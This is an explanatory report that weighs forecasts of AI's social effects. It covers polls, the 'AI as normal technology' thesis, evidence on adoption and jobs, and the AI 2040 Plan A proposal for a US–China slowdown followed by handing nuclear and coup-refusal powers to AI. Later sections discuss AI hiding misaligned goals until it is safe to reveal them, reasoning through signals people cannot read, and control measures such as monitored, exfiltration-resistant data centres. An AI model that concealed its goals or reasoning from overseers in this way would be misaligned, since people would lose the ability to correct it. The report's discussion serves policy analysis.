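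The public is gloomier about AI than experts are, even though it tends to expect slower progress. Where public and expert forecasts of AI capabilities in LEAP differed, the public's were slower 71% of the time. Stanford HAI states that experts expect generative AI to assist 80% of US work hours by 2030, but LEAP's own median was 18%, so the higher figure is probably a misprint.

Elon University's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence by 2040* (2024) reports an October 2023 poll of 1,021 American adults on whether AI's effects by 2040 would be more positive or more negative.

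| Area | More positive | More negative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 36% | 22% | 21% |
| Day-to-day work tasks | 31% | 29% | 18% |
| Job opportunities | 10% | 55% | 18% |
| Relationships with others | 7% | 46% | 21% |
| Politics and elections | 7% | 51% | 24% |
| Privacy | 5% | 66% | 17% |

Only 1% thought AI would have little or no effect on job opportunities by 2040. The remaining options covered whether the effects would be good or bad, not how large they would be, so the other 99% didn't necessarily expect upheaval. Someone who expected slightly fewer vacancies and someone who expected the end of paid work could both choose "far more negative than positive". The poll had no questions about earlier years, and neither did Elon's canvass of experts about 2035, so neither can be used to test a forecast about 2027.

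A later Elon University survey, SSRS's *Public Views on Being Human in 2035*, asked 1,005 American adults in July 2025 how they expected AI to affect 12 human capacities by 2035. More people expected harm than benefit for each capacity. According to Stanford HAI, 48% of adults expected AI to harm people's decision-making, compared with 30% of the experts in the canvass.

### Letting AI make decisions

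Gawdat's hopes for a handover depend on AI reliably acting in people's interests. In a 2023 poll, Elon University asked whether it is possible to design AI programs that can "consistently make decisions in people's best interest in complex situations". Of those polled, 31% said yes, 31% said no and 38% were not sure.

People's answers to this question don't establish whether they would hand decisions over to AI. They might think such a program is possible but not trust any company to build it, or they might want to make their own choices even if a machine would choose better. Few human doctors or officials make consistently good decisions in complex situations, so someone could also doubt that AI would meet this standard and still prefer it to a human.

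Answers about particular fields give some idea of where resistance would be strongest, though most are about AI's effects or trustworthiness rather than who should decide. Respondents were most positive about medicine, as the Pew and Elon tables show, but fewer than half of American adults in either survey expected AI's effect there to be mainly positive. A patient can also welcome an AI that spots tumours and still want a doctor to choose the treatment.

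Fairness may be the best argument for using AI in hiring. In Ipsos' 2025 international survey, 54% of people trusted AI not to discriminate, while 45% trusted other people not to. But trust in AI varied greatly by country in 2023, from 83% in Thailand to 38% in the United States and 33% in Sweden. An applicant who thinks software is less biased than a manager may still want a person to hear an appeal.

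An AI system can't manage someone's savings without access to their financial records. In 2023 only half of people trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data, and in the United States 32% did. People may hand over the data anyway if the service is convenient enough, as many already do with other apps.

Few Americans expected AI to improve elections or criminal justice, and only 31% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The average across countries was 54%, and Singapore's share was 81%. Distrust of politicians could make people more willing to replace them with AI, which is roughly Gawdat's position. But distrust could equally make people refuse, because the same politicians would choose the system and write its instructions.

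To measure support for a handover, a pollster would have to ask whether people would accept an AI system's decision that nobody could overturn. Suppose 60% would let AI decide on a medical treatment if a doctor could overrule it, and 15% would if nobody could. A single question about "letting AI decide" could produce either number, depending on whether people assumed a doctor could overrule the AI.

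Public opinion could also affect whether the forecasts come true, since many assume that governments will not slow AI down. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that across 25 countries people were on balance more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In the United States, 41% said federal regulation of AI would not go far enough and 27% said it would go too far, according to Stanford HAI. Someone who wants stricter rules may only want labels on AI-generated images, so these answers do not show majority support for a pause. They do suggest that a government trying to slow AI down would start with more voters on its side than against it.

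## The case for slow change, and the record of adoption and jobs

Two-thirds of the people Ipsos surveys expect AI to change their daily lives profoundly within three to five years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect the change to take decades. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025, two weeks after AI 2027 came out. It is now the best-known alternative to that scenario.

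Narayanan and Kapoor class AI as a "normal" technology alongside electricity and the internet, so the term allows for large effects. In Mounk's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan compares AI's effect on mental work to what earlier industrial revolutions did to physical work. He and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* mainly about speed and control. They describe what they consider the median outcome but attach no probabilities to it, so their forecast is harder to score than the AI Futures Project's.

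### From a new method to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to social effects into stages. The software examples below come from Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation to a World Bank conference.

| Stage | Example in software | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Large language models | Unsolved research problems and the cost of experiments |
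| Products | An AI code editor | The work of making a model reliable enough for a particular use |
| Early adoption | People who make simple apps with AI | The time it takes to learn a tool and change habits |
| Adaptation | Software tailored closely to each user | Organisations, contracts and laws |

A breakthrough can speed up the first stage without speeding up the last. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, products also need long testing. The essay's example is a tool from the hospital software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed about two-thirds of cases when researchers checked it in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so part of its apparent accuracy came from doctors who had already spotted the illness.

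Much of what workers know is also tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down. An AI system can learn the rules on insurance claims from documents, but it may have to handle real claims under supervision to learn how an experienced claims handler deals with an angry customer whose papers are incomplete. The rate at which customers make claims would then limit how fast it could learn.

Speeding up one stage may do little to shorten the whole process. In Mounk's interview *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, notes that new cancer compounds still need years of clinical trials. Suppose a drug takes two years to discover and eight to test and approve. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, the total falls from 10 years to 8.2, a saving of only 18%. AI would have to shorten the trials as well to make a large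 difference, but researchers would still have to wait for patients' bodies to respond to treatment.

In some fields, faster work may not benefit society much. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that competition in legal services and scientific research turns productivity gains into arms races. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to file five times as many documents, neither gains an advantage, but the judge has five times as much to read.

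### How factories switched to electricity

Electrification is the standard historical comparison. The economic historian Paul David examined it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. Thomas Edison opened his New York power station in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories. Their share took about two more decades to reach half, and manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s.

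David argued that owners had to rebuild their factories to get most of the benefit of electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Machines had to stand near the shafts, which often ran through several floors and turned even when most of the machines were idle. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some energy but barely changed the work.

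The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the rest. David calculated that growth in this motor capacity could statistically account for about half of the 1920s acceleration in manufacturing productivity. But an owner whose old factory still ran well had little reason to tear it down, and few architects or engineers knew how to design the new kind.

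A law firm that uses AI to draft the same memos for the same partners to check is at the same stage as the factory with one big motor. It might gain much more by reorganising how it takes on cases, trains juniors and charges clients, but this would be riskier and take longer. If we count from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the year 2027 corresponds to about 1887 for electricity, when hardly any factories had changed.

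The comparison probably makes AI look too slow, because some of those forty years were spent on power stations, wiring and new buildings, and people already have the phones and computers they need to use AI. If half of the delay was physical and AI avoids all of it, the productivity surge would still come about 20 years after ChatGPT, in the early 2040s. One historical case can't establish how large the physical share was, or whether offices are easier to reorganise than factories.

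### Whether AI can skip the slow stages

The most obvious objection to the electrification comparison is that AI companies can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and write in the guide that they first dismissed the sense of unusually rapid change as a cognitive bias but later decided they were wrong. People who adopted the internet in the 1990s had years to get used to it while prices fell, whereas anyone who hears of a new use for AI has to decide at once whether to try it.

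But having access to AI doesn't mean people use it. The clearest example is ChatGPT's reasoning models, which were much better than its other models and could be selected from a menu. Nearly a year after their release, fewer than 1% of free users and fewer than 7% of paying users chose them on a given day, according to O'Reilly, a technology publisher.

Later evidence supports the case for faster change. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which automatically switched to a reasoning model when a question seemed to need one. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, this dramatically increased the use of reasoning models, and users didn't have to learn anything. Some barriers that seem to come from people's habits may therefore disappear quickly once a company changes its product, but a hospital's liability for a wrong diagnosis is much harder to remove that way.

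AI might also help with its own adoption. OpenAI already sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models into their operations. If AI agents could do that work, many more firms could afford it. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that the hardest barriers to remove are not technical. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment, although the problems caused by the delay are widely recognized. Better software engineers, whether human or AI, would not by themselves settle the disputes over funding and responsibility that hold up its replacement.

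Their answer is strong for air traffic control but weaker for a web design agency, which has no regulator and can change its methods in a week. New firms can also avoid reorganising by starting with AI, and take customers from older firms that are slow to change. This would bring sudden changes in a few lightly regulated industries while hospitals, schools and courts changed slowly.

Some critics think the dispute is really about how capable AI will become. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that if AI can eventually do everything people can, including manage other AI systems, it is almost true by definition that no jobs will be left. He also suggests a method, in which a company pays people to let it record them doing a task and then trains its next model on the recordings. This could plausibly automate a lot of work, but it doesn't establish when that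 would happen. Someone has to pay for recordings of thousands of kinds of work, and some customers will want a person, or some laws will require one, even when a machine is better.

Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but argues that AI could still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. It also argues that gradual early effects don't prove that AI will keep behaving like past technologies. That is logically correct, and it makes early adoption figures weaker evidence against forecasts that AI will depart from that pattern later.

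### When AI speeds up AI research

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for slow change is weakest for AI research. An AI company can use a new model on the day it finishes training. It needs no outside customer and few permissions, and its staff understand the tool better than anyone else. Most of the limits they describe barely apply there, so slow adoption in hospitals is poor evidence against a forecast that AI will automate AI research in 2027.

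Their statements on the subject have become more guarded. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as saying in 2025 that recursive self-improvement, if it arrived, would not be an exception to the usual patterns. That September, he and Kapoor wrote in the guide that self-improvement would not produce superintelligence, because better technical design cannot overcome barriers outside the AI. In a footnote, they admitted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that it was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved self-improvement.

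By July 2026 Narayanan had made the exception part of his main argument. In a conference keynote, published as Narayanan (2026), *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, for example from recursive self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously but wasn't very worried about it, and he argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. That could be true even if AI research is fully automated, because firms would still need time to put the results to use.

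In August 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay whose title says that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research (listed in *The newsletter at a glance*). The evidence is two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues (2026). Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering on research questions from unpublished papers, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are a very small sample, though the failures fit METR's later finding that AI had sped up research at Anthropic mostly as a tool that people used.

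In his latest statements, Narayanan still compares AI with earlier technologies but says more about choices over what to build. He defended the comparison in Klein's *Intelligence Isn’t Power*, a New York Times podcast from October 2026. Five days later, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argued in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* that the complete automation of human labour is only one of several directions in which AI can develop. They think too much research aims at automation and too little at helping teams of people and AI work together. If they are right, a forecast of job losses depends partly on what companies decide to build.

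Slow adoption also offers little protection against misuse. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted the case for slow effects on jobs but was far more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan, replying in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, agreed that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. They want governments to prepare defences across society. Amodei's fear of an agent swarm taking over the internet is therefore consistent with slow change in offices.

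### How many people and firms use AI

A popular chart shows that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, faster than Instagram or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the chart compares ChatGPT with products that had reasons to start slowly. Social networks are of little use until other people join, and Netflix began with a small catalogue and a subscription fee. They add that ChatGPT took about another year to reach 200 million.

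That slowdown did not last. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues using OpenAI's records, put weekly users at 700 million in July 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's adults. They sent about 18 billion messages a week, or 26 each. More than 70% of the messages were unrelated to work, and most were requests for practical advice, information or help with writing.

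This data on ChatGPT use is some of the best direct evidence on daily life because it records what people did rather than what they remember doing. Use was very wide but fairly light, with the average user sending fewer than four messages a day. The data can't show what people would have done without ChatGPT. Some messages, such as a question about a recipe, may have replaced a web search, and others, such as one about a lump in the breast, may have changed when someone saw a doctor.

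The US Census Bureau regularly surveys a large sample of firms about AI. It previously asked whether they used AI to produce goods or services, but later widened the question to any business function, such as marketing or accounting. This change sharply raised the share of firms reporting AI use, so figures from before and after it don't form a single trend. On the new question, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026).

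At that pace of half a percentage point a month, about 30% of firms will use AI by the end of 2027 and half by early 2031. This is slow compared with ChatGPT's growth, but use inside each firm could grow faster than the share of firms. A firm counts as a user whether one employee asks a chatbot to polish a letter or the whole business runs on AI agents. The share also gives little weight to the biggest employers, because there are few of them.

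The guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors said they used AI, many of them for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis was 11% in 2023 and 12% in 2024. Doctors' most consequential use of AI thus hardly grew in a year of rapid technical progress, though the figures are two years old and predate much better models.

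### Whether people produce more with AI

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. About a third were academics and PhD students, and the rest included engineers, researchers, founders and managers. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work, the median answers were that AI had increased it by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question.

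The difference between gains in speed and gains in value matters because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise not have done. A researcher may build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week and truthfully report a huge gain in speed, but the dashboard adds almost no value if the project didn't need one.

Asked the same question about different years, the median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. This forecast implies that progress at work continues but doesn't explode. There are several reasons to think even the current figures are too high:

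- Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been likelier to do so.
- METR's own staff, who knew that developers in an earlier experiment had overestimated their time savings by 40 percentage points, reported the smallest gains.
- Seven respondents claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

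Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). At the top of that range, each release takes more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 times the coding for 1.3 times the releases).

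Some of the extra code may be waste. Some may also go into more thorough testing, internal tools, or products not yet released, none of which are included in a count of releases. Downloads are limited by people's attention, and a user with one good calendar app doesn't need three. The finding is good evidence that code volume exaggerates what customers get, but weaker evidence about how much they will get once companies have adjusted.

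Company demonstrations need similar care. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, with three colleagues, pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. Simple operating systems are also a common student project, and the agents could copy from many examples online. The group still saw the result as part of the growing evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

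If AI helps firms, their profits should eventually rise. The consulting company McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37%. A company whose profit rose 0.1% counts the same as one whose profit rose 20%, so the share could stay flat even if companies that already had gains were gaining more. The answers are also managers' own estimates, and managers can't easily separate the effect of AI from everything else that happened that year.

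### Jobs and young workers

American unemployment was still below 5% in May 2026, and Thompson noted that employment and wages were rising even in some occupations that had seemed vulnerable to automation. Garicano made a similar point about translators, customer service agents and programmers. He told Mounk that the amount of translation work had not fallen, even though translation looked like a solved problem.

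Total employment can hide large changes in a small group. Suppose 2.5 million Americans in their early twenties would normally hold jobs that AI does well, and AI removes 19% of those jobs, or 475,000. Even if none of the people affected found other work, unemployment would rise by less than 0.3 percentage points in a labour force of about 170 million. Low unemployment therefore rules out mass job losses, but not serious trouble for people starting their careers.

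Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University look for effects of AI on employment in payroll records covering millions of American workers. They compare people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, with people of the same age in less exposed ones. In August 2025 they reported a 13% relative fall in employment among the more exposed young workers, whom they called "canaries in the coal mine". In their August 2026 update they put the gap at 19%, though they also said in its title that there has been no widespread displacement.

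Critics reply that hiring in these occupations weakened in 2022, when interest rates rose and technology companies ended the rapid hiring of the pandemic years. Few firms could have reorganised around ChatGPT so soon after its release. The Stanford group partly accounts for this by comparing workers within the same firm, which removes shocks that affect all of a firm's staff equally. But when money is tight, a firm may cut junior programmers before junior sales staff for reasons unrelated to AI. A relative gap can also grow because other jobs are doing well.

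It is harder to blame events in 2022 for a gap that has kept widening, so AI is probably part of the cause by now. The payroll records can't show how much of the gap is due to AI, or what happened to the people who were not hired. Some may have stayed at university or taken jobs in other fields.

In May 2025, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. If the jobs disappeared at a constant percentage rate over five years, about 13% would go each year, and 30% would be gone by the end of 2027. If the two Stanford figures are comparable, relative employment in the most exposed jobs fell from 87% to 81% of its expected level in a year, a drop of about 7%. That is roughly half the 13% annual rate, and it covers only the most exposed occupations. Amodei could still be right if most of the losses come near the end of the five years.

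### What each side expected for 2026, and what 2027 can test

Narayanan and Kapoor made no numerical forecast for 2026. When the AI 2027 team asked them what 2027 would look like, they answered "pretty much like the world in 2025". AI 2027 predicted that by late 2026 AI would have taken some jobs and created others, and that junior software engineers would struggle to find work. The labour market of 2026 fits both accounts, so it doesn't show which is right.

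In the AI 2027 scenario, companies almost stop hiring new programmers in the summer of 2027, and widespread job losses follow in 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect firms to still be learning that year how to use the AI they already have. In June 2026 they published an essay arguing that AI would not replace software engineers at all.

They have also made predictions about AI's abilities that are easier to test. They think human forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone could predict about politics, so they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. AI had roughly caught up with superforecasters by July 2026, and a clear lead would be evidence against this prediction. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. An AI that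 raised more money for charity than human canvassers would not refute this, because people often give to charity willingly.

The table gives thresholds for the end of 2027, which are rough judgements based on the trends above. Neither side has agreed to them.

| Measure | Latest figure | Would count against slow change | Would count against rapid change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms that use AI, on the Census Bureau's new question | 22% | Above 45% | 30% or below |
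| Companies that report any effect of AI on operating profit | 37% | Above 60% | Still below 40% |
| Employment gap for young workers in exposed jobs | 19% | Above 35%, with a similar gap among older workers | Below 20% |
| US unemployment | Below 5% in May 2026 | Above 8%, with losses concentrated in office jobs | Below 5%, though this is weak evidence |
| AI compared with expert forecasters on political events | About level | AI clearly ahead of trained teams | Still about level |

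A recession unrelated to AI could push unemployment past the threshold, so the type of job lost matters. The last column tests only forecasts of rapid social change, because a company could develop a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 while every figure in the table barely changed.

None of these measures covers home life. The American Time Use Survey, in which people record how they spent the previous day, would better show whether AI had changed how long they spend on housework, childcare, study or friends. Its results usually come out the following summer, so the 2027 results will probably not arrive until mid-2028.

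## AI 2040, a plan to hand over control after a decade

Narayanan and Kapoor expect habits, contracts and laws to slow AI's effects for decades without anyone planning it. The AI 2027 forecasters think these have little effect inside AI companies, so they want governments to slow development on purpose. AI 2040: Plan A, their proposal published on 9 July 2026, ends with people handing their most dangerous decisions to AI in 2040.

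AI Futures Project's announcement post, *AI 2040*, calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", so the year 2040 is not a forecast of when a handover will happen. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that he and his co-authors put the chance of governments following Plan A, or something like it, at between 5% and 20%. According to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*, the group was still correcting the scenario in late September, so its figures can differ between copies.

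### The course the authors want to avoid

In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments took no decisive action. Kokotajlo sees five large dangers in that course. He worries most about people losing control of AI, followed by the concentration of power in a few companies or officials, a world war, the loss of nearly all jobs, and misuse by terrorists and criminals. He thinks war could break out before any AI turned against people, for example if Russia had lost its jobs to American companies and feared that their AI would soon find a way to counter its nuclear weapons.

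The authors imagine that AI dominates the 2028 US presidential election and that the winner then has five options.

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Lets AI companies race |
| C | Slows them by a few months at most, so as to stay ahead of China |
| B | Does the same, and also sabotages Chinese AI to protect its lead |
| A | Makes a deal with China that each side can verify, and slows development for about a decade |
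| S | Shuts down the development of new AI but keeps existing systems |

In AI 2040's versions of Plans B, C and D, talks with China fail because the United States won't let China check whether Americans are keeping their side of the deal.

### How the agreement would work

| When | What happens in Plan A |
|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | AI improves but still can't do all coding without people |
| 2029 | The new president pursues a deal with China |
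| Early 2030s | Both countries raise a shared limit on AI capability in step |
| Mid-2030s | They stop at Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
| 2036–2037 | Only 8% of Americans have jobs |
| 2040 | People hand some powers to AI, and superintelligence follows |

The deal depends on control of computer chips. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario but is not a listed author, explains the steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Only a few companies design or make advanced AI chips, so the two governments can order them to supply only licensed customers, and can send inspectors to check. Officials trace existing chips by checking sales records and looking for huge data centres. The authors estimate that this would find 98.5% of them. Both countries then move the chips to sites that the other side can audit. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready,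 and Kokotajlo expects it to add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

Under the plan, each country regulates its own companies, and there is no global regulator. Companies cannot use automated AI research to improve their systems as fast as possible, but they can still make more copies of the AI they have, even after the halt in the mid-2030s.

They must also publish what happens in the data centres where they train AI, including their methods and the designs of their models. They can keep data centres that serve customers private. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this openness the "beating heart" of the proposal. Kokotajlo compares it to ingredient labels on food. If a chatbot favoured its maker when people asked for career advice, outsiders could check the training records for signs that the company had intended this.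 Publication would also help companies in other countries catch up, so that no single company or government controlled all the best AI.

The last part of the deal is a way to partly undo it. Companies would keep building data centres, so if the deal collapsed after several years, a new race could start with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power. AI 2040 therefore proposes that each side be able to destroy the chips the other has added since the deal. Each could hold a kill switch for its rival's new data centres, or the United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the rival could destroy the buildings without attacking the owner's territory. Destroying the chips would not erase years of published research, so the two countries could not fully return to where they started.

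### Life during the slowdown

Axios' *First look* (2026) summed up the group's recommendation as "slow everything down". Kokotajlo expects the period to feel faster than any other in history, because enough copies of an AI that is only as good as top experts could still transform the economy.

He treats AI systems and robots as a second population of workers that might double twice a year. Suppose AI starts out producing 1% of an economy's output and quadruples its production every year, while people keep producing the same amount.

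| Year | Output from people | Output from AI | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 99 | 1 | |
| 1 | 99 | 4 | 3% |
| 2 | 99 | 16 | 12% |
| 3 | 99 | 64 | 42% |
| 4 | 99 | 256 | 118% |

Growth looks ordinary in the first year and exceeds anything in history by the fourth. The example leaves out shortages of land, energy and minerals, which could stop the process early.

In the scenario, governments limit growth to about one doubling a year by capping the number of chips and robots and letting companies trade permits for them. The limit is partly meant to stop small differences in growth from upsetting the balance of power. Alexander points out that if the United States grew 150% a year and China 100%, the American economy would gain a ninefold advantage over China's in ten years.

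An economy that doubles every year is 32 times as large after five years. At 3% a year, the same growth would take about 117 years. The scenario's growth rate for 2032 and 2033 is about 85% a year, which would make the economy 22 times as large after five years. A footnote in the plan, quoted by a reader under the AI Futures Project's announcement, puts world economic growth over the 2030s at about 200-fold, or an average of 70% a year.

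About 60% of American adults have jobs today, so a fall to 8% would end paid work for most families. People would live on a "citizen's dividend", which governments would fund by selling the permits. Alexander values it at $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for the rapid fall in prices. The second figure is hard to interpret because paying it to about 340 million Americans would cost some $540 trillion a year, more than 17 times the size of today's US economy. Even with growth of 85% a year, an economy would take more than four and a half years to expand that much, so the figure must depend heavily on the price adjustment.

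Kokotajlo expects people to feel very rich, with cheap goods and new homes built by robots. He is much less sure about the rest of their lives. He expects today's political factions to break up and many ideologies to give way to new ones, some of them devised by AI. Reliable lie detectors arrive in the mid-2030s, and voters press politicians to answer questions while being tested. He admits that powerful people could instead use the detectors to find and remove whistleblowers. When Rodriguez asked whether people would experience this positively, he answered "Oh, no" and called it "very bewildering and scary", though he thinks it could turn out well.

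The dividend replaces people's wages but not the bargaining power that comes from being needed. Kokotajlo worries that governments will care less about citizens who are only "mouths to feed", and Gawdat similarly fears that the owners of machines will cut people's basic income. To address this, AI 2040 proposes spreading AI across many companies and countries and giving voters honest AI advisers. This would help people notice if a government was betraying them, but they could no longer put pressure on it by going on strike.

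### Why about ten years

AI 2040 proposes handing over control after a decade, arguing that alignment, the work of giving AI the goals its makers intend, needs years, and that a deal between rivals may not last much longer than a decade.

Kokotajlo thinks alignment will probably take more than a year. A capable AI with the wrong goals could hide them until it no longer needed to, so a company can't rely on testing to find every fault. Researchers may have to stop several times and start again with a different design. Safe designs may also be slower. AI systems now do much of their reasoning in written notes that people can read. In his rough example, a system that passed unreadable signals to itself might be five times as efficient, and a company racing its competitors would find that hard to turn down.

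He doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in ten years, but he finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, thinking 100 times as fast as people, could do it in a few years. In the scenario, people spend the first half of the 2030s developing AI of that level and the second half using it.

Alexander gives several reasons not to take fifty years:

- Treaties break down. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, and the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades.
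- A government could train a dangerous AI on the 1.5% of chips that inspectors miss. The authors estimate that it would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.
- Better chips and algorithms might eventually let a university laboratory train dangerous AI, and inspectors could not watch every laboratory.
- Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might help prevent would continue in the meantime.

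In a hypothetical example, if research speed rose in proportion to the number of chips, a project with 1.5% of them would need 67 years to do what all of them could do in one. If speed rose only with the square root of the number of chips, the project would need about eight years. How long the slowdown can safely last depends heavily on which assumption is closer to the truth.

The decade is a judgement, like Gawdat's 12 to 15 years, but the AI Futures Project gives reasons that others can dispute one by one. Alexander cares less about the exact year. He says the story has superintelligence follow soon after the 2040 handover only to keep the plot moving. If the trusted AI systems wanted until 2100 to be sure superintelligence was safe, he says, people should wait.

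### What must come before the handover

The authors want people to trust AI with more only as the evidence for its safety improves:

1. Companies keep AI in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies monitor it, and teams of attackers test the defences.
2. Researchers study and retrain the AI until it is honest and cooperative in every situation they can test.
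3. The AI then works on alignment itself, with the aim of designing systems whose good behaviour people can prove, or nearly prove.
4. Countries and companies decide which values to give these systems.

People wait until then to hand over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Elected leaders and the Chinese leadership still make everyday policy, but AI controls the nuclear missiles and refuses to go along with a coup or a launch without reason. Nobody can overrule the refusal, so this is a true handover, though a much narrower one than Gawdat hopes for.

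People could still dispute where the boundary between the two layers lies. A president might send troops into a city after a disputed election and call it law enforcement, while opponents call it a coup. The AI would have to decide which it was, so the AI would have the final say on how far its own power extends.

The plan is less clear about who decides that AI is ready. Alexander writes that "we" hand over control once "we're very certain" that AI is fully aligned, but he doesn't say who "we" are. The United States and China set the limits on capability together. He describes other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", so most of the world's people would have little say in the plan's most important decision.

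AI 2040 argues that handing over control would be wise if alignment had been solved, but it doesn't treat the handover as inevitable. Kokotajlo says that under Plan A "we're not forced to hand off to AIs", and that people could keep delaying if the problems remained. Alexander argues for the handover because, once AI is trustworthy, the greatest remaining dangers, such as nuclear war, come from people. However, his reasons for not waiting too long would also pressure governments to declare alignment solved before it was.

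Until 2040, people can still extend the halt or destroy the newest chips. After that, they would have no leverage over the AI, Mowshowitz writes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* on thezvi. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments follow the plan. The authors see a 5–20% chance that governments will follow it, so the chance that they follow it and avoid catastrophe is about 4–17%.

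### Published research and hidden chips

A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement objected that limits on data centres are not enough, because if researchers can publish freely, someone may discover a learning method so efficient that dangerous AI runs on modest hardware. The commenter wants to restrict what researchers may tell one another, as the United States has done with nuclear weapons research.

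One author replied that such limits would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe, though he was open to them if governments were willing and could reduce the harm. Another commenter pointed out that if only officials in Washington and Beijing knew of the efficient method, each government could run it without the other finding out. Secrecy would therefore protect against small groups but make the deal between the two main rivals harder to keep.

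Another reader doubted that regulators could slow research much, even with full access. In his imagined example, an Indian company publishes a harmless-sounding improvement that also makes AI smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff and many unrelated complaints to handle, and by the time it reacts, several other companies have copied the method. He thinks governments should dismantle the factories that make advanced chips, because physical objects are easier to control than ideas. He estimates that rebuilding them would take 10 to 20 years, which would give negotiators time to revive a broken deal.

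An author conceded that this might be at least as good as Plan A, but he worried that a hidden store of 100,000 chips might give its owner a much larger advantage in a world without AI than in a world full of it. The reader answered that such a project would also need robots and factories to turn its AI into power, and these would be easy to spot in a world that had given them up.

### Whether the delay is worth its cost

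Some readers of Astral Codex Ten objected that slowing AI down would delay useful inventions and weaken the best tool for dealing with other problems. Alexander replies that Plan A would still bring a cure for cancer by 2035, sooner than most supporters of rapid progress expect. His argument holds only if AI is as powerful as he thinks. He accepts that he is wrong about everything if AI without a slowdown would have brought only a few useful inventions in the 2040s.

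The disagreement depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk of human extinction, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose superintelligence in 2030 would prevent all later deaths, and that a ten-year delay saved nobody in the meantime. The delay would then lead to 600 million deaths, or about 7.5% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be justified if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 7.5 percentage points.

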